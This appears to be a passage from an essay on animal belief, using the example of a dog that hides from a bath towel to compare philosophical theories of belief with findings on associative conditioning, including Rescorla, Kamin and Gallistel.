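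The rule is too permissive in one respect. The dog might have learned to hide from the towel, the taps and the shampoo separately, because a bath followed each of them. The baths would then explain why it hides from each item, but the dog itself might have only these separate associations and no thought of a bath. The evidence for a belief would be stronger if the dog saw its owner wash another dog in a paddling pool, and then hid the first time the pool came out for its own bath.

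### Clever Hans

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, a retired schoolteacher called Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with his hoof. A commission of experts found no sign of trickery, and Hans could answer other people's questions too. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans and found that he usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst noticed that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question, which started Hans tapping. When Hans reached the right number, they raised their heads a little without realising it, and he stopped.

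The sums seemed to have nothing in common except that Hans got them right. Someone applying Bennett's rule before Pfungst's tests could reasonably have credited Hans with arithmetic. But there was a single trigger, and people missed it because they were studying the questions and the horse, not the questioner. We can easily make this mistake with any animal, because we tend to describe its situation in terms of what matters to us. Honesty doesn't prevent it either, since von Osten seems to have sincerely believed in the horse's ability.

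Pfungst's results show that the onlookers were wrong about what Hans knew, but not that he had no beliefs. He had become very good at reading small movements, even those of strangers, and may well have expected a treat for stopping at the right moment.

The dog's owner could make a similar mistake. Before a bath she may close the doors or speak in a coaxing voice, and the dog may be responding to that. She could check by having a friend fetch the towel without knowing whether a bath is planned. If the dog stays where it is, it was probably not responding to the towel before. It might still have been expecting a bath, though, since a coaxing voice can be as good a sign of one as a towel.

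### The intentional stance

Bennett argues that we would still need to talk about the dog's beliefs if we had a complete account of its brain, even if every movement has a physical cause. Suppose a predator threatens an animal, and a physiologist knows almost everything about the state of its brain. He can predict that it will move towards a tree and make climbing movements, but unless his prediction is perfect, he can't tell whether it will hold on tightly enough to get away. Someone who knows only that the animal wants to escape, and how well it judges its surroundings, can predict that it will do something that improves its chances, but not whether it will climb, swim or lie still.

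The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief on this kind of prediction. As the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* explains, we take a "design stance" towards a computer when we treat it as an object made to perform certain functions. We take the "intentional stance" towards something when we treat it as a rational being whose beliefs bear on its goals, and predict its behaviour on that basis. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of attributing beliefs. On one, asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether they have a virus. On the other, which he calls interpretationism, it is more like asking whether they have style or talent. Dennett draws on both views, holding that beliefs are objective patterns that we can see only by taking the intentional stance.

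On this view, the dog believes a bath is coming if treating it as a rational animal that dislikes baths lets us predict much that we would otherwise miss, whatever is going on inside it. We might predict, for instance, that it will slip out into the garden if the bedroom door is shut, and come out of hiding once the towel is back in the cupboard. If all it ever does is dive under the bed when the towel appears, the rule "it dives when it sees the towel" predicts just as much, and we have no reason to mention a belief.

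A standard objection is that this makes it too easy to count as having beliefs. We can also take the intentional stance towards a thermostat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives an example: we can say that the thermostat closes its switch at noon because it perceives that the temperature is below 65 degrees and wants it to be 65. If being predictable in this way is enough for having beliefs, the thermostat has beliefs.

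Dennett largely accepts this, but argues that the thermostat's beliefs are so thin that they are barely about anything. The same mechanism, connected to a float in a water tank, would regulate the water level with no change to its inner workings. So nothing in the mechanism makes its states about warmth rather than water. If we gave it several ways of sensing the temperature, let it notice people shivering and let it order more fuel, it would be much harder to move to a water tank without rebuilding it or having it react to the change. The richer its connections with the world, the more definitely its states are about one thing rather than another. Dennett thinks real belief does not suddenly begin at any point along the way.

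This explains why a dog is a better candidate than a thermostat, but many people will still think that the thermostat has no beliefs. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett supports this view with a "unity condition", which says that we should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if no single mechanical explanation covers the same range of cases. One mechanism covers everything the thermostat does, whereas an animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different things. This seems to me the better answer, because it makes clear what belief talk has to contribute. It also means that if a dog only ever dives at the sight of the towel, we should not ascribe beliefs about baths to it, for the same reason that we should not ascribe beliefs to the thermostat.

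### Dispositions to act, think and feel

Eric Schwitzgebel, the best-known recent defender of dispositionalism, thinks that to believe something is to fit a stereotype well enough. Andrews and Radenovic, in *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, use his example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this will tend to say so, to offer beer to guests, and to be surprised to find the fridge empty. None of these tendencies is essential, just as a hot-tempered person need not lose their temper at every provocation. Andrews and Radenovic suggest that a dog that believes there is a meaty bone in the yard will tend to dig for it when hungry, salivate in anticipation, and be surprised if the bone is gone.

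The stereotype for a dog that believes a bath is coming might include hiding, trembling, refusing to go near the bathroom, and relaxing when the owner uses the towel on the dishes. A dog that does most of this believes that a bath is coming, and one that only hides does not. If the dog does about half, Schwitzgebel would say that it is in between, and that once we know all its dispositions there is nothing further to find out. He says the same about people. A woman may sincerely say that race has nothing to do with intelligence and yet associate black faces with ignorance. It would be misleading to say simply that she does or does not believe what she says.

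According to Andrews and Radenovic, dispositionalism differs from interpretationism because the dispositions belong to the dog, however anyone interprets them. An observer who expects a dog to show its beliefs as a person would may misjudge what it believes. However, Schwitzgebel's stereotypes also include feelings, and a dog's trembling is only indirect evidence of how it feels. Dispositionalism therefore makes it easier to investigate whether a dog has a belief, but the part that depends on feelings may still be hard to establish.

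### Something inside the dog

Representationalists think that behaviour is evidence of a belief but not what the belief consists in. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs involve sentences in an inner "language of thought", which an animal could have without being able to speak. These sentences have parts that can be rearranged, so anyone who can believe that Jack loves Jill can also believe that Jill loves Jack. The dog would therefore need an inner symbol for baths that it could also use in other thoughts, for example that the other dog is about to have one. Andrews and Radenovic complain that Fodor doesn't explain why, if other animals have an inner language, none of them has an external one. They add that mental maps might do some of what these inner sentences do, since we can rearrange the parts of a map to represent something new.

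The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum also take a belief to be a part of the mind that produces behaviour, a "concrete particular with causal powers" (quoted in Curry 2023, *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*). They object that dispositions do not explain how beliefs cause what we do. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Science of Belief*, compare finding out what belief is to finding out what gold is. People first identified gold by how it looked, and chemistry later established what the samples had in common. In the same way, cognitive science should find the laws that govern how the mind forms, stores and changes beliefs.

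On this view, the dog believes that a bath is coming if it has an inner state with that content which obeys enough of those laws. If the sight of the towel triggers the dive directly, the dog has no such belief, even if it is useful to talk as if it did. Two dogs could behave identically in every situation we have observed and still differ in whether they have the belief. Porot and Mandelbaum think that when assuming beliefs improves our predictions, we should be more confident that beliefs exist, but we do not yet know whether this dog believes a bath is coming. The answer also depends on how closely the dog's states must resemble ours to count as beliefs. Curry asks whether a person and a moth could share the belief that a light is on when their inner states function so differently, and the theory does not yet provide an answer.

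Curry thinks the two sides are talking about different things. At 7:28 one evening his cats were meowing for their dinner, which he does not serve until nine. He says they falsely believed it was dinner time, by which he means that they had a familiar pattern of dispositions. He makes no claim about the mechanism that produced it. Whether the cats also have the inner states that Mandelbaum looks for is a question for science. On this view, the dog has a belief in the everyday sense if its dispositions are rich enough, but the mechanism behind them remains an open question.

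This sensibly avoids arguing about a word, but it won't satisfy someone who says that the dog has "merely formed an association", because that person is usually making a claim about the mechanism that produces the behaviour. An owner who says that the dog hid *because* it thought a bath was coming may well be making a causal claim too, that the thought made it hide.

### Starzak and Newen's criteria

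Starzak and Newen assume that beliefs are real inner states, but they don't try to settle every detail of the right theory of belief first. They propose three criteria for ascribing beliefs.

1. The animal has states that carry information and are not tied to one response. It can combine them with other information and with different desires.
2. The states have some structure. Typically, they represent things and their properties separately, so that the same thing can have different properties and different things can share one.
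3. The animal is sensitive to new information, can group it with what it already knows about the same thing or kind of situation, and adjusts its states when the evidence changes.

The grey parrot Alex illustrates the second criterion, because he could class the same object as red, as round and as wooden. Rats in an eight-armed maze illustrate all three. They can learn that if one arm has ordinary food in the morning, another will have chocolate at midday. They keep track of the kind of food, the place and the time, and can learn new combinations. Starzak and Newen conclude that the rats have a basic form of belief, with far fewer connections to other beliefs than a five-year-old's would have in the same maze.

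A dog that has dived under a bed once has not met any of these criteria. To meet the first, it would have to use its expectation of a bath in different ways, perhaps hiding at home, lying down on the pavement outside the groomer's, and walking up to the tub on a very hot day. To meet the second, it might distinguish a bath for itself from one for the other dog. To meet the third, it should stop treating the towel as a sign of a bath once its owner uses it only for the dishes. A dog could do all of this to some extent, and Starzak and Newen would then call its state more or less belief-like.

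These criteria are stricter than Bennett's rule. A dog that responds to a dozen different signs of a bath, but always by hiding, satisfies that rule. Starzak and Newen would compare it to the piping plover with its broken-wing display. In such cases, they think, a single state both registers the situation and directs the response, so there is no separate belief to combine with different desires. Their test handles the dog that has merely memorised a list better than Bennett's does. But it may be too strict for an animal that has only one useful thing to do, since a prisoner in a locked cell can believe that the guard is coming even if he can only wait.

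An animal can also meet the criteria well in one area and poorly in another. Vervet monkeys' representations of eagles, snakes and leopards are closely tied to particular ways of escaping, but the monkeys use what they know about one another for many purposes. So even if a dog has beliefs about its owner, its reaction to the towel may not involve a belief.

### Morgan's canon

In 1892 C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if we can fairly explain it by a lower one, a rule psychologists now call Morgan's canon. He used it against George Romanes, who thought that dogs had a general idea of being good to eat, apart from any particular food. Morgan replied that a more modest mental capacity, recognising particular things as good to eat, was enough to explain everything the dogs did.

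Later psychologists often took the canon to forbid any talk of animal minds. B. F. Skinner praised Morgan for dispensing with mental states in explaining animal behaviour. Curry argues that this misreads Morgan, who began by asking what would be going on in his own mind if he behaved as the animal did. The first explanation he thought of was therefore always a human one, and the canon required him to consider others before settling on it. He also explicitly allowed appeals to higher processes when there is independent evidence that the animal has them.

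#### What makes a process lower?

Morgan ranked automatic behaviour lowest, then behaviour that experience can shape, then behaviour that comes from abstract reasoning. But evolution does not arrange abilities on a ladder, so it is not obvious how to rank them. Bennett admits that he has no general definition of "lower", though he gives some clear cases. An explanation that doesn't mention thoughts is lower than one that does. "The dog thinks there is a bone there" is lower than "the dog remembers burying a bone there and thinks that buried bones stay put". Wanting one's companions to climb a tree is lower than wanting them to believe there is a leopard nearby.

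People often defend the canon by saying that lower explanations are simpler. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are several kinds of simplicity, and they can conflict. For example, chimpanzees take account of what a rival can see before going for food. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call think the simplest explanation is that chimpanzees understand seeing, because otherwise they must have learned a separate rule for every situation. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk think it is simplest to suppose that chimpanzees only keep track of behaviour, because they would have to do so anyway to work out what others see.

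The same problem arises with the dog. We could say that it has learned to hide from the towel, the taps, the shampoo and the groomer's car park, which involves no thoughts about baths but requires four separate links. Or we could say that it expects a bath, which requires a single, more sophisticated state. We can't choose between these explanations on simplicity alone. Sara Shettleworth has a better reason for favouring associative explanations. Associative learning is very widespread among animals, so it is more likely to be at work in any given case. But that is evidence about animals, which other evidence could outweigh, and it helps only if an association and a belief are competing explanations.

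#### The opposite mistake

Morgan's canon guards only against crediting an animal with too much. Elliott Sober warns that it may lead us to miss ways in which animals really are like us. Fodor made the point by asking why we shouldn't instead forbid explaining an action by a lower faculty whenever a higher one would do. Frans de Waal argues that for closely related species, assuming that similar behaviour has different causes may be less parsimonious, because it requires more evolutionary changes.

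Curry replies that the two mistakes are not equally likely. People readily see purposes where there are none, and he cites evidence that scientific training does not fully remove this tendency. It therefore makes sense to be especially careful about the first explanation that comes to mind. But people also tend to assume that humans are superior, which can lead researchers to make the opposite mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1999 study by Povinelli's group in which an experimenter faced the place where a reward was hidden but looked above it. The chimpanzees found the reward, while the children chose at random. The researchers took this as evidence that the children had the more sophisticated understanding, because they had realised that the experimenter was distracted. They may be right, but they probably would not have said the same of the chimpanzees if the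 results had been reversed.

We can also easily hold animals to a standard that people do not meet. Cameron Buckner gives the example of psychologists who credit an animal with remembering an event only if it can mentally replay it, although human memory reconstructs and invents a great deal. Similarly, someone might deny that the dog believes a bath is coming, on the grounds that it hides even when the towel is obviously for the dishes. But many people flinch at the sound of a dentist's drill when they have only come to collect a friend, and we do not conclude that they have no beliefs about dentists.

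The canon is most useful as a reason to investigate. Before an owner decides that her dog is expecting a bath, she should find out whether it would hide from any large piece of cloth. Until she has checked, she isn't justified in saying either that the dog believes a bath is coming or that it doesn't.

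## What does an animal learn when it learns by association?

People who say that the dog has "merely formed an association" usually mean that the towel and the bath went together often enough that the towel now produces the reaction the bath used to produce. This view goes back to Ivan Pavlov, who gave dogs meat powder along with a signal such as a bell until the bell alone made them salivate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pavlov thought that any sight, sound or smell could become such a signal, and Edward Thorndike held that a response becomes more firmly attached to a situation the more often the two have occurred together. If this were a complete account of association, the dog could hide without expecting a bath or anything else.

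In *Pavlovian Conditioning* (1988), the psychologist Robert Rescorla found much the same picture in the textbooks of his day and rejected almost all of it. Animals often learn in five or six trials, and sometimes in one. Their reaction to the cue can also differ from their reaction to the outcome. A shock makes a rat more active, but a tone that signals a shock makes it keep still. If the signal is a visible prod, the rat tries to cover it with whatever material is available. The dog likewise struggles in the tub but hides from the towel.

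### Pairings that teach nothing

Rescorla's experiments twenty years earlier had shown that an animal can experience a cue and an outcome together many times without coming to fear the cue. In *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, Rescorla (1968) first taught hungry rats to press a bar for food. A frightened rat stops pressing, so he measured a rat's fear of a tone by how much less it pressed while the tone was on.

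Rescorla divided 24 rats into three groups, and in each of five training sessions every rat heard twelve two-minute tones. The first group received twelve brief shocks per session at random times, regardless of the tone. The second had the same schedule, but without the shocks that would have come when the tone was off, which left about 2.4 per session. The third also received about 2.4 shocks per session, but at random times. Afterwards, only the second group pressed much less when they heard the tone. The first group kept pressing, even though they had received as many shocks during the tone, on average, as the second.

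In a second experiment, Rescorla divided 80 rats into ten groups and varied the chance of a shock in any two-minute period, both with and without the tone. Rats showed little or no fear of the tone when the chance of a shock was 0.4 whether or not it was on. In other groups, the chance stayed at 0.4 with the tone but was 0.2, 0.1 or zero without it, and the lower it was without the tone, the more the rats feared the tone. Rats with a 0.1 chance of a shock during the tone and none without it feared the tone considerably more than rats with a 0.4 chance throughout, although they received far fewer shocks while it was on.

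Psychologists call this difference between the two probabilities the contingency between cue and outcome. If a dog gets a bath on four days in ten whether or not the towel comes out, it can't use the towel to predict baths, so it should not learn to fear the towel. If baths happen only on days when the towel stays in the cupboard, the towel should become a sign of safety. Rescorla found the equivalent in dogs, which became less afraid when they heard a tone that had never accompanied a shock in sessions where shocks were otherwise common.

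#### Blocking

An animal may learn almost nothing from a perfectly reliable cue if it already has another one. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, measured fear by how much rats stopped pressing a bar for food. He divided the number of presses during a three-minute cue by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the cue made no difference, and a ratio of zero means the rat did not press at all during the cue.

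Kamin gave one group of rats 16 trials in which a noise came before a shock, then eight in which the noise and a light came on together before the shock. When he tested these rats with the light alone, their ratio was 0.45. Rats that had only the eight trials with both cues had a ratio of 0.05, which showed that they strongly feared the light. Rats that had 24 trials with the noise, and none in which the light came before a shock, had a ratio of 0.44. So after eight pairings of light and shock, the rats that had already learned about the noise feared the light about as little as rats that had no such pairings. Kamin called this effect blocking.

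Kamin first suspected that the noise held the rats' attention, so they never noticed the light. But of 153 rats he had trained with the noise, 106 were less suppressed on the trial when he first added the light than on the trial before, and only 17 were more suppressed. The rats had also learned a little from that one trial. When he later paired the light alone with shock, they came to fear it slightly faster than rats new to the light.

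Kamin then raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps when he added the light, and blocking almost disappeared, with a ratio of 0.14 for the light. Rats that received 4 milliamps from the start scored 0.36, so a strong shock did not have this effect by itself. He proposed that an animal learns about a cue only if the outcome surprises it. This need only be the kind of surprise that Tinklepaugh's monkeys showed, which involves no thought about one's own beliefs.

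### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, expressed this idea as an equation for how much a cue's strength changes on a single trial:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

- V is the associative strength of a cue, or how strongly the cue predicts the outcome, and ΔV is the change in it on this trial.
- α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how noticeable the cue is.
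- β is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the outcome and affects how fast the animal learns about it.
- λ is the greatest total strength that the outcome can support. It is zero on trials when the outcome does not occur.
- ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on the trial.

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the outcome that occurs and the outcome the animal expected from all the cues together. Suppose αβ is 0.3 for the dog and the towel, and λ is 1 for a bath. The first bath is a complete surprise, so the towel gains 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. The dog partly expects the second bath, so the towel gains only 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21.

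| Bath | Towel's strength before | Prediction error | Gain | Towel's strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.83 |

Now suppose the owner starts running the tap when she fetches the towel, and the tap is as noticeable as the towel. The dog already expects most of the bath, so the prediction error is only 0.17, and the tap gains 0.3 × 0.17 = 0.05. As a new cue on its own, it would have gained 0.30. Over further baths, the towel and the tap gain equally from the remaining error, so the tap's strength levels off at about 0.08. This matches Kamin's finding that many more trials with the light and the noise together did not weaken blocking.

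The rule also explains why a stronger shock prevented blocking. If the owner switches to a nasty flea shampoo at the same time as she starts running the tap, and this raises λ to 1.5, the tap gains 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.20. If the towel comes out without the tap running and no bath follows, λ is zero, the error is −0.83, and the towel's strength falls by 0.25 to 0.58. A dish rack that comes out with the towel that day ends up with a strength of −0.25, and so signals that there will be no bath.

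To explain Rescorla's results with the tone, we have to count the experimental box as a cue. Shocks that come without the tone strengthen the association between the box and shock. The rat is still in the box when the tone sounds, so it already expects a shock. A shock that comes with the tone therefore produces little prediction error, and the tone gains little associative strength.

Psychologists have used the Rescorla-Wagner model, a single line of arithmetic, well beyond animal learning. In *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, Siegel and Allan (1996) list research on verbal learning, colour after-effects and people's judgements of which things go together.

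### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that an animal's attention to a cue does not change, because α stays the same throughout training. Pearce and Hall (1980) distinguish between theories of blocking on which the outcome stops producing learning, which include this one, and theories on which the animal stops learning about the cue. On the second kind of theory, the dog might stop paying attention to the tap after finding that it predicts nothing that the towel doesn't. Kamin's results do not rule this out, provided that the rats stopped attending to the light only after the first trial. Later experiments have supported each kind of theory in different settings.

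The rule also treats how noticeable the cue is (its α) separately from how effective the outcome is. If a taste were a better signal of illness than a light and a noise, its α would have to be higher, so it should also be a better signal of pain. But in an experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling, which Rescorla describes, rats more readily associated a taste with illness, and a light and noise with pain. Pavlov was therefore wrong that any signal would work. Animals seem to start conditioning with some idea of which things are likely to go together, or at least with a tendency to learn as if they did.

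The rule's most important limitation here is that it reduces everything the dog has learned about the towel to one number. A strength of 0.83 could describe a dog that expects a bath or one that expects the vet, and a dog that expects a bath now or one that expects it in an hour. If the dog had learned only this number, it would be hard to argue that it expects a bath in particular. But there is good evidence that animals learn more than the strength of an association.

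### What the outcome is

Suppose the cupboard door squeaks whenever the owner fetches the towel, and this goes on for months before the dog's first bath. Then baths begin, and for the first few the towel is already out, so there is no squeak. No bath has yet followed a squeak, so if the dog then hides when it hears the door, it must have learned that the squeak goes with the towel before either mattered to it.

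In 1939 W. J. Brogden presented dogs with a bell and a light together about 200 times, with no further consequences. He then followed one of the two with a shock to the paw until the dogs lifted the paw in response to that stimulus. When he tested the other stimulus alone, they often lifted the paw for that too, whereas dogs that had never had the bell and the light together hardly ever did. Psychologists call this effect sensory preconditioning. The old view that learning transfers a reaction from one stimulus to another cannot explain it, because there was no reaction to transfer during those 200 trials.

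In 1972 Ross Rizley and Rescorla used rats to find out what an animal retains in such cases. The rats first learned that one cue came before another, and then that the second cue came before a shock, so that they feared both. The researchers then presented the second cue alone until the rats stopped fearing it. The rats stopped fearing the first cue too, as would be expected if they feared it because it made them think of the second. But when rats learned to fear the second cue before the first was paired with it, they went on fearing the first even after they had stopped fearing the second. They seem to have connected the first cue directly with fear, with no memory of what it had signalled.

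So an association can include information about the outcome, but it does not have to. A dog might have either kind of association, and we could not tell which by watching it hide.

#### Changing the outcome after training

Another method is to change the value of the outcome after the animal has learned about the cue, without presenting the cue again. In 1975, Peter Holland and Rescorla did this with rats that had learned to become active when they heard a signal for food. They then fed the rats without the signal and spun them at high speed afterwards, which put the rats off the food. When the signal next sounded, the rats were less active than before, although it had never preceded the spinning. This makes sense if the signal activates a representation of the food, which the rats now dislike. If the rats had only learned to react to the signal, they should have reacted as they did before.

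Fear can also change in this way. In 1974 Rescorla taught rats that a cue came before a mild shock, then gave them stronger shocks without the cue. Afterwards, the cue frightened them more. Likewise, an antelope that knows the smell of lions from a few half-hearted chases may fear the smell more after a lion mauls it, even if the wind kept it from smelling that lion.

In 1981, Holland trained rats to associate a tone with food, then paired the tone with a drug that made them ill, with no food present. The rats later ate less of the food, although they had never been ill after eating it. Presumably the tone had brought the food to mind just before they felt sick. If so, the representation of an absent outcome can take the place of the outcome in further learning.

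The animal may also represent which of several good outcomes is coming. Rescorla describes an experiment with Ruth Colwill in which rats could pull a chain for a food pellet or press a lever for sugar water. A cue that signalled pellets made them favour the chain, and a cue that signalled sugar water made them favour the lever. Had the cues told the rats only that something nice was on its way, neither should have favoured one action over the other. (Researchers also change the value of an outcome that an animal's own action produces, in order to tell goal-directed actions from habits.)

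An animal can associate a cue with something that has parts. Pigeons in Rescorla's laboratory learned that a red light and a striped light each signalled food. A new signal then came before a light that was half red and half striped, and the birds came to peck at the new signal. They might have linked it to red and to stripes separately, or to the combination. To find out which, Rescorla taught some birds that the combination still brought food but red and stripes alone did not, and taught others the reverse. Pecking at the new signal depended on whether the combination still brought food. When a different signal had come before red on some trials and stripes on others, pecking depended on whether the separate parts still brought food. The pigeons had evidently treated the combination as a thing in its own right.

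Rescorla advised his students to think of an animal in a conditioning experiment as a scientist looking for the cause of something. The comparison is a good way to remember when animals will learn, but it is much less reliable as a description of what goes on in a rat, because the Rescorla-Wagner rule reproduces many of the same results without representing causes.

### When the outcome comes

Animals also learn when to expect an outcome. In 1977 J. R. Millenson and colleagues trained rabbits with a tone that came before a mild shock near the eye, which makes a rabbit close its inner eyelid. The shock came 200 milliseconds after the tone began on some trials and 700 milliseconds after on others. On test trials the rabbits tended to close the eyelid twice, once around each of the two times. This would be hard to explain if the rabbits had learned only an association of a certain strength between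 the tone and the shock, because a single strength doesn't specify when the shock will come.

Animals also seem able to combine two time intervals. In 1995 Robert Cole, Robert Barnet and Ralph Miller gave rats a cue, then a gap of a few seconds, then a shock. Because of the gap, the rats showed little fear of the cue. The researchers then presented the same cue followed immediately by a second one, without a shock. The rats feared the second cue more than the first, although it had never been paired with a shock. The second cue filled the time when the gap had been, so a rat that remembered both intervals would expect the shock just as that cue ended.

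For the dog, this would be like learning that a bath comes ten minutes after the towel, and later that the tap starts eight minutes after the towel. A dog that kept track of both intervals could expect a bath two minutes after the tap starts, even if it had never heard the tap before a bath.

### Link strengths or stored quantities?

Most researchers now accept that animals form representations, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, but they still disagree about how much of animal learning to explain by representations and how much by association. The psychologist Randy Gallistel takes an extreme position, arguing that the experiments on timing show that conditioning does not work by strengthening links at all.

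Gallistel's argument begins with the fact that different experiences can produce the same link strength. In the example, the towel's strength was 0.66 after three baths. It would have been the same after a single bath if αβ had been 0.66, and it would hover around that value after years in which a bath followed the towel two times out of three. Nobody could work out from 0.66 alone how many baths there had been, how reliably they followed the towel, or how long afterwards they came. But an animal's behaviour can depend on these facts, and the animal can combine them in ways its training never required. Gallistel concludes that the brain must store quantities, such as the ten minutes between towel and bath, in a form it can later read and calculate with. He thinks conditioning is more like recording a measurement than gradually strengthening a connection.

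Associationists reply that a single link doesn't have to encode everything. A link connects representations, and the representation of the bath can include what a bath is like, however simple the link to it. To explain timing, they suppose that a cue sets off a series of internal states, some active early and others late, each with its own link. If the bath comes after ten minutes, the states active at around ten minutes acquire the strongest links, so the dog braces itself at the right time without any part of its brain representing the number ten.

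This is a good answer to the rabbit experiment, because two delays would strengthen the links of two sets of states. Associationists can also explain the rats that feared the second cue. That cue came on just when the first had led the rats to expect a shock, so they may have associated it with the expected shock. This explanation is harder to defend when rats learn the interval between the two cues before they have had any shocks. Miller's group later reported that rats can combine intervals in that order too.

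Gallistel's argument therefore succeeds against the view that all an animal retains is a single strength. It is less successful against a network of many links. If the pattern of links determines when the dog expects water, the pattern carries information about when the water will come, and what remains in dispute is the form in which the brain keeps that information. (Whether either form amounts to a proposition is another question.)

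#### How the spacing of rewards affects learning

Recent work makes difficulties for both sides. With fixed values of α and β, the Rescorla-Wagner rule implies that an animal learns the same amount from a pairing of cue and outcome however long ago the last one was, unless something else about the situation has changed. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone and then gave them a drop of sugar water. They counted a mouse as having learned once it began to lick at the tone, before the drop arrived. This took an average of 94 trials when trials were a minute apart and 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart. Both groups therefore needed about the same total training time, even though one had about a tenth as many trials.

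When rewards were 30 seconds to ten minutes apart, the amount that mice learned from each one was proportional to the time between them. Similarly, mice with three times as long between shocks learned to freeze in a third as many trials. The Rescorla-Wagner rule could explain this if long waits without sugar water weaken the surroundings as a cue and leave more for the tone to gain. To test this, Burke and colleagues gave some mice six trials a day, a minute apart, and then left them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes. The extra time did not make them learn noticeably faster than other mice with a minute between trials.

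As Gallistel would expect, time mattered in these results and the number of trials did not. But his theories also imply that leaving out half the rewards should not change how many rewards an animal needs. The theories depend on the ratio between the time from one reward to the next and the time the animal hears the tone per reward, and leaving out half the rewards doubles both. When the mice got sugar water on only half of the trials, however, they learned after about 45 rewards, roughly half as many as usual.

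Burke and colleagues explain this with a model that some of them had proposed earlier. In the model, whenever a reward arrives, the animal updates its estimate of how often the tone comes before a reward, and from this it works out how often a reward follows the tone. The rarer the rewards, the more it learns from each. The model fitted the data better than the two rivals they tested, one of which represented time by a series of internal states, as associationists propose. But the proportional rule predicted that mice with an hour between trials would learn in 1.3 trials, and they took 3.6. So we can't use it to work out how many monthly baths it would take to make a dog afraid of the towel.

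## Why might a learned association count as a belief?

Gallistel and his opponents disagree about how the brain stores what an animal has learned, but both sides can accept that the dog in some sense expects a bath. Some philosophers argue that such an expectation is a belief, or close enough to one that having been learned by association is not reason enough to deny it the name. David Hume made the earliest argument of this kind. Frank Ramsey, Jonathan Bennett and Fred Dretske later made arguments that rely less on ideas in the mind and more on what the animal does.

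### Hume's dog and Leibniz's dog

Hume's *Of the reason of animals*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), describes a dog that infers from a man's tone of voice that he is angry and expects to be punished. The dog uses what it hears to predict something it does not yet perceive, and it can do so only because the two have gone together before. If beatings follow one gesture for a while and then follow a different one, the dog will come to expect a beating after the second.

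Hume thought people form most of their beliefs in the same way. Nobody who sees a piece of iron doubts that it will be heavy, but hardly anyone could give an argument that the next piece of iron must resemble the last. In a 1748 chapter also called *Of the Reason of Animals*, he wrote that any such argument would be too difficult for animals, children, most adults, and even philosophers going about their daily business. Something simpler must produce these expectations. He called it custom, the tendency to pass from one thing to whatever has usually accompanied it. Mattey summarises the theory in *Notes on Hume's Treatise* by saying that a belief is a lively idea that arises from a present impression because the two have constantly gone together. On this theory, the dog needs only to hear the angry voice and vividly think of a beating to believe that a beating is coming.

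Hume also used animals to test theories of the human mind. He argued that if people and dogs both form expectations, the same explanation should work for both, so any theory that explains expectation by subtle reasoning must be wrong. He explained a bird's skill in building a nest differently, as instinct, but added that reason itself is "a wonderful and unintelligible instinct in our souls", since nobody can say why past experience should affect us as it does.

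A generation earlier, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had used a similar example to draw the opposite conclusion. He wrote in the *Monadology* (1714) that dogs run from a stick because they remember the pain it caused them. Leibniz took this to be memory imitating reason. In his view, the dog associates the stick with pain but has no idea why one follows the other, so it cannot tell when the connection will fail. He thought this was why people can trap animals so easily.

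Leibniz admitted that people, like animals, rely on learned association in three-quarters of their actions. Most of us expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has, and only the astronomer expects it for a reason. This largely supports Hume's view that learned association can produce belief, because the rest of us also believe the sun will rise. Leibniz distinguished expecting something from habit from expecting it for a reason, but a dog that expects something from habit could still believe it.

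Hume's argument has a different weakness, because he assumed that people and dogs end up in the same state when they learn in the same way. The child whose father always makes dinner could learn either a link between two thoughts or a proposition from the same evenings. A woman who has learned from experience that her bus is usually late can act on that belief by leaving home later or warning a visitor, and she can wonder whether the new timetable has changed anything. Hume knew that people go further than animals. He attributed this to such things as keeping more causes in view, following longer chains of consequences, forming general maxims, and learning from books and conversation, all of which he regarded as improvements on a capacity that animals share. He may have been right, but the dog's flinch at an angry voice does not show that he was. A further objection is that a lively idea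 may not be a judgement at all. Hume's argument does work against anyone who says that the dog has no belief *because* it learned by association, since that reasoning would rule out most human beliefs too.

### Ramsey's chicken

In his symposium with Moore, *Facts and Propositions* (1927), Frank Ramsey suggested a definition of animal belief that does not mention ideas. He wrote that we can say a chicken believes a certain sort of caterpillar to be poisonous, and mean merely that it avoids eating such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. The belief is about poison because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous, whereas if they are not, the chicken misses a meal. In general, actions that are useful if and only if *p* might count as a belief that *p*, and the belief is true if *p*.

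On this view, the dog that hides under the bed believes that a bath is coming, as most owners would say, because hiding is useful if a bath is coming and a waste of time if the towel is for the dishes. In the second case, the dog's belief is false.

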